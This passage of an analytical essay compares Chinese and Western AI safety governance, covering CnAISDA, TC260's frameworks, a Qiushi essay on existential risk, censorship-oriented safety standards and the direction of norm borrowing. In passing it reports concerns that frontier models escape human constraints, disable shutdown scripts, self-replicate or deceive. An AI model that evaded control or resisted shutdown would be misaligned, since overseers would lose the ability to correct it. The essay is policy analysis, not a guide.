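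Singer and colleagues conclude that foreign ideas about safety spread into China without a treaty because well-placed people adapted them to Chinese politics. They also think the government supported CnAISDA largely because it wanted a place in international discussions. The association's name reflects both aims, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

The English and Chinese versions of CnAISDA's founding proposal also differ. In the English version, CnAISDA proposed to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version mentions only early warnings, not thresholds. This could be a loose translation, but the difference matters because a threshold would give a developer a definite point at which to stop.

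CnAISDA may also lose its international role. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that China's new world AI organisation, WAICO, would replace CnAISDA as the main channel for safety diplomacy. TC260 names WAICO as a leading platform for cooperation in its 2026 framework. WAICO gives priority to capacity-building, so frontier risks could get less attention if it took over.

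### How far the concern has reached in the Party

China's leaders have gradually used stronger language about AI safety. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. In February 2025 the national emergency plan listed AI incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China needed systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and TC260 repeated those three phrases in its 2026 framework.

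In November 2026 Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said the essay contained the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

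Party officials read Qiushi to learn which positions are acceptable, so the essay makes it safer for a regulator or scientist to raise the subject, but it doesn't require companies to do anything. The essay also concerns global governance, where China wants to lead, so its warning could serve Chinese diplomacy as well as reflect real alarm.

### What "safety" includes

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics, argues that Western observers see more agreement than exists. The Chinese government's safety standard for generative AI, which took effect in November 2025, lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Developers must test their models with at least 2,000 questions and update them every month. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the 2024 safety commitments helped write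 the standard, so Colville doubts that they mean the same thing by "safety" as Anthropic does.

A set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standard, treats defending human rights as a possible threat to state power. Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes that preserve Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised government policy instead. Qwen suggested some, along with official programmes. The test used only a few questions and three models, but the results are consistent with the standard.

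The framework covers both kinds of safety. In the first version, TC260 warned about threats to "ideological security" a few pages before it warned about AI seizing control. The important difference between the two concerns is how much force each has.

| Instrument | Legal force | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on generative AI, 2023 | Binding on services for the public | Political content, discrimination and users' rights |
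| Safety standard, 2025 | Formally a recommendation, but regulators use it to approve models | 31 risks, with political content first |
| TC260's framework, 2024–2026 | Guidance | Adds weapons, loss of control and dangerous agents |
| Company commitments, 2024 and 2025 | Voluntary | Tests before and after release |
| Laboratory frameworks and benchmarks | Research | Dangerous capabilities, deception and self-replication |

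The ideas that became prominent abroad are mostly in the lower rows of the table. Regulators can refuse to approve a chatbot because of its political answers, but no published rule appears to require a company to withhold a model that reaches a certain level of ability in hacking or biology. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues were still urging regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks.

Colville's argument is strongest as a warning about ambiguous terms, since a shared promise to conduct "safety testing" could leave Chinese companies doing exactly what they do now. It is weaker as a claim about what Chinese experts believe, because censoring models does not require worrying that they will disable shutdown scripts. Censorship has also given the Chinese government powers that could serve other purposes. Unlike American federal regulators, Chinese regulators already register public models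 and require an assessment before release, so they could add a test for biological weapons to that procedure.

### Borrowing or independent discovery

The passage on weapons is the clearest case of borrowing, because it shares both an unusual sequence of ideas and much of its wording with an earlier American text. The examples of misbehaving models are also borrowed, though as facts rather than as rules. Scientists acknowledge such borrowing more readily than regulators do. The ForesightSafety benchmark paper cites foreign benchmarks throughout, as academic work requires, whereas TC260 presents its framework as a product of Chinese initiatives.

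The principle of human control has a longer history in China. Fu Ying led work on principles for controllable AI in 2019, and the official call for human control came in 2021, two years before Bletchley. Concern among Chinese scientists goes back to the late 2010s. It is hard to tell whether they reached it on their own or by reading foreign work, because their field is international. Planning for AI emergencies seems mostly domestic in origin. TC260 took the four stages of its emergency planning, prevention through recovery, from a law that China already used for floods and epidemics.

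The timing also suggests that Chinese regulators were responding to researchers and incidents rather than following Washington. The American government turned against safety language in January 2025, yet TC260 strengthened its own that September and again a year later. This seems to fit the theory of expert networks better than the theory that norms spread from a dominant state. But Chinese models were also becoming more capable over those two years, which would have given regulators a reason to worry even if they had read nothing from abroad.

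### Chinese rules abroad

No American or EU law appears to derive from a Chinese AI rule. The most plausible candidate for such borrowing is the requirement to label AI-generated content. In 2022, China adopted rules that required conspicuous labels on deepfakes, and they took effect well before the EU's AI Act. But the European Commission had already proposed a duty to disclose deepfakes in April 2021, so the EU did not need a Chinese model. In 2023, China also required assessments before release, two years before the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied, but the Chinese assessments mainly concerned content that European law protects.

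Zhang and colleagues describe Chinese guidance, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and recent laws in California and New York as increasingly similar. All mention weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The American laws require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, an idea that came from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The similarity therefore comes more from Chinese interest in Western ideas, or from a common response to the same technology, than from Chinese influence on the West.

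This one-way pattern could be a source effect, since an American legislator would gain little by praising a Chinese rule. But there are simpler explanations. Western companies built most of the early frontier models and met the problems first, and many Chinese rules are tied to political controls that Western governments would reject whoever proposed them. Western governments may also have borrowed from Chinese rules without crediting them, as TC260 did with Biden's order.

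Chinese technical work spreads more easily. Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on red-teaming, and Chinese researchers publish their benchmarks in English for anyone to use. TC260's 2026 framework also has an English edition, with an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, which many governments are only beginning to regulate. If American or European standards writers later use the same categories in the same order, comparing the texts could reveal the borrowing even if they don't cite the framework.
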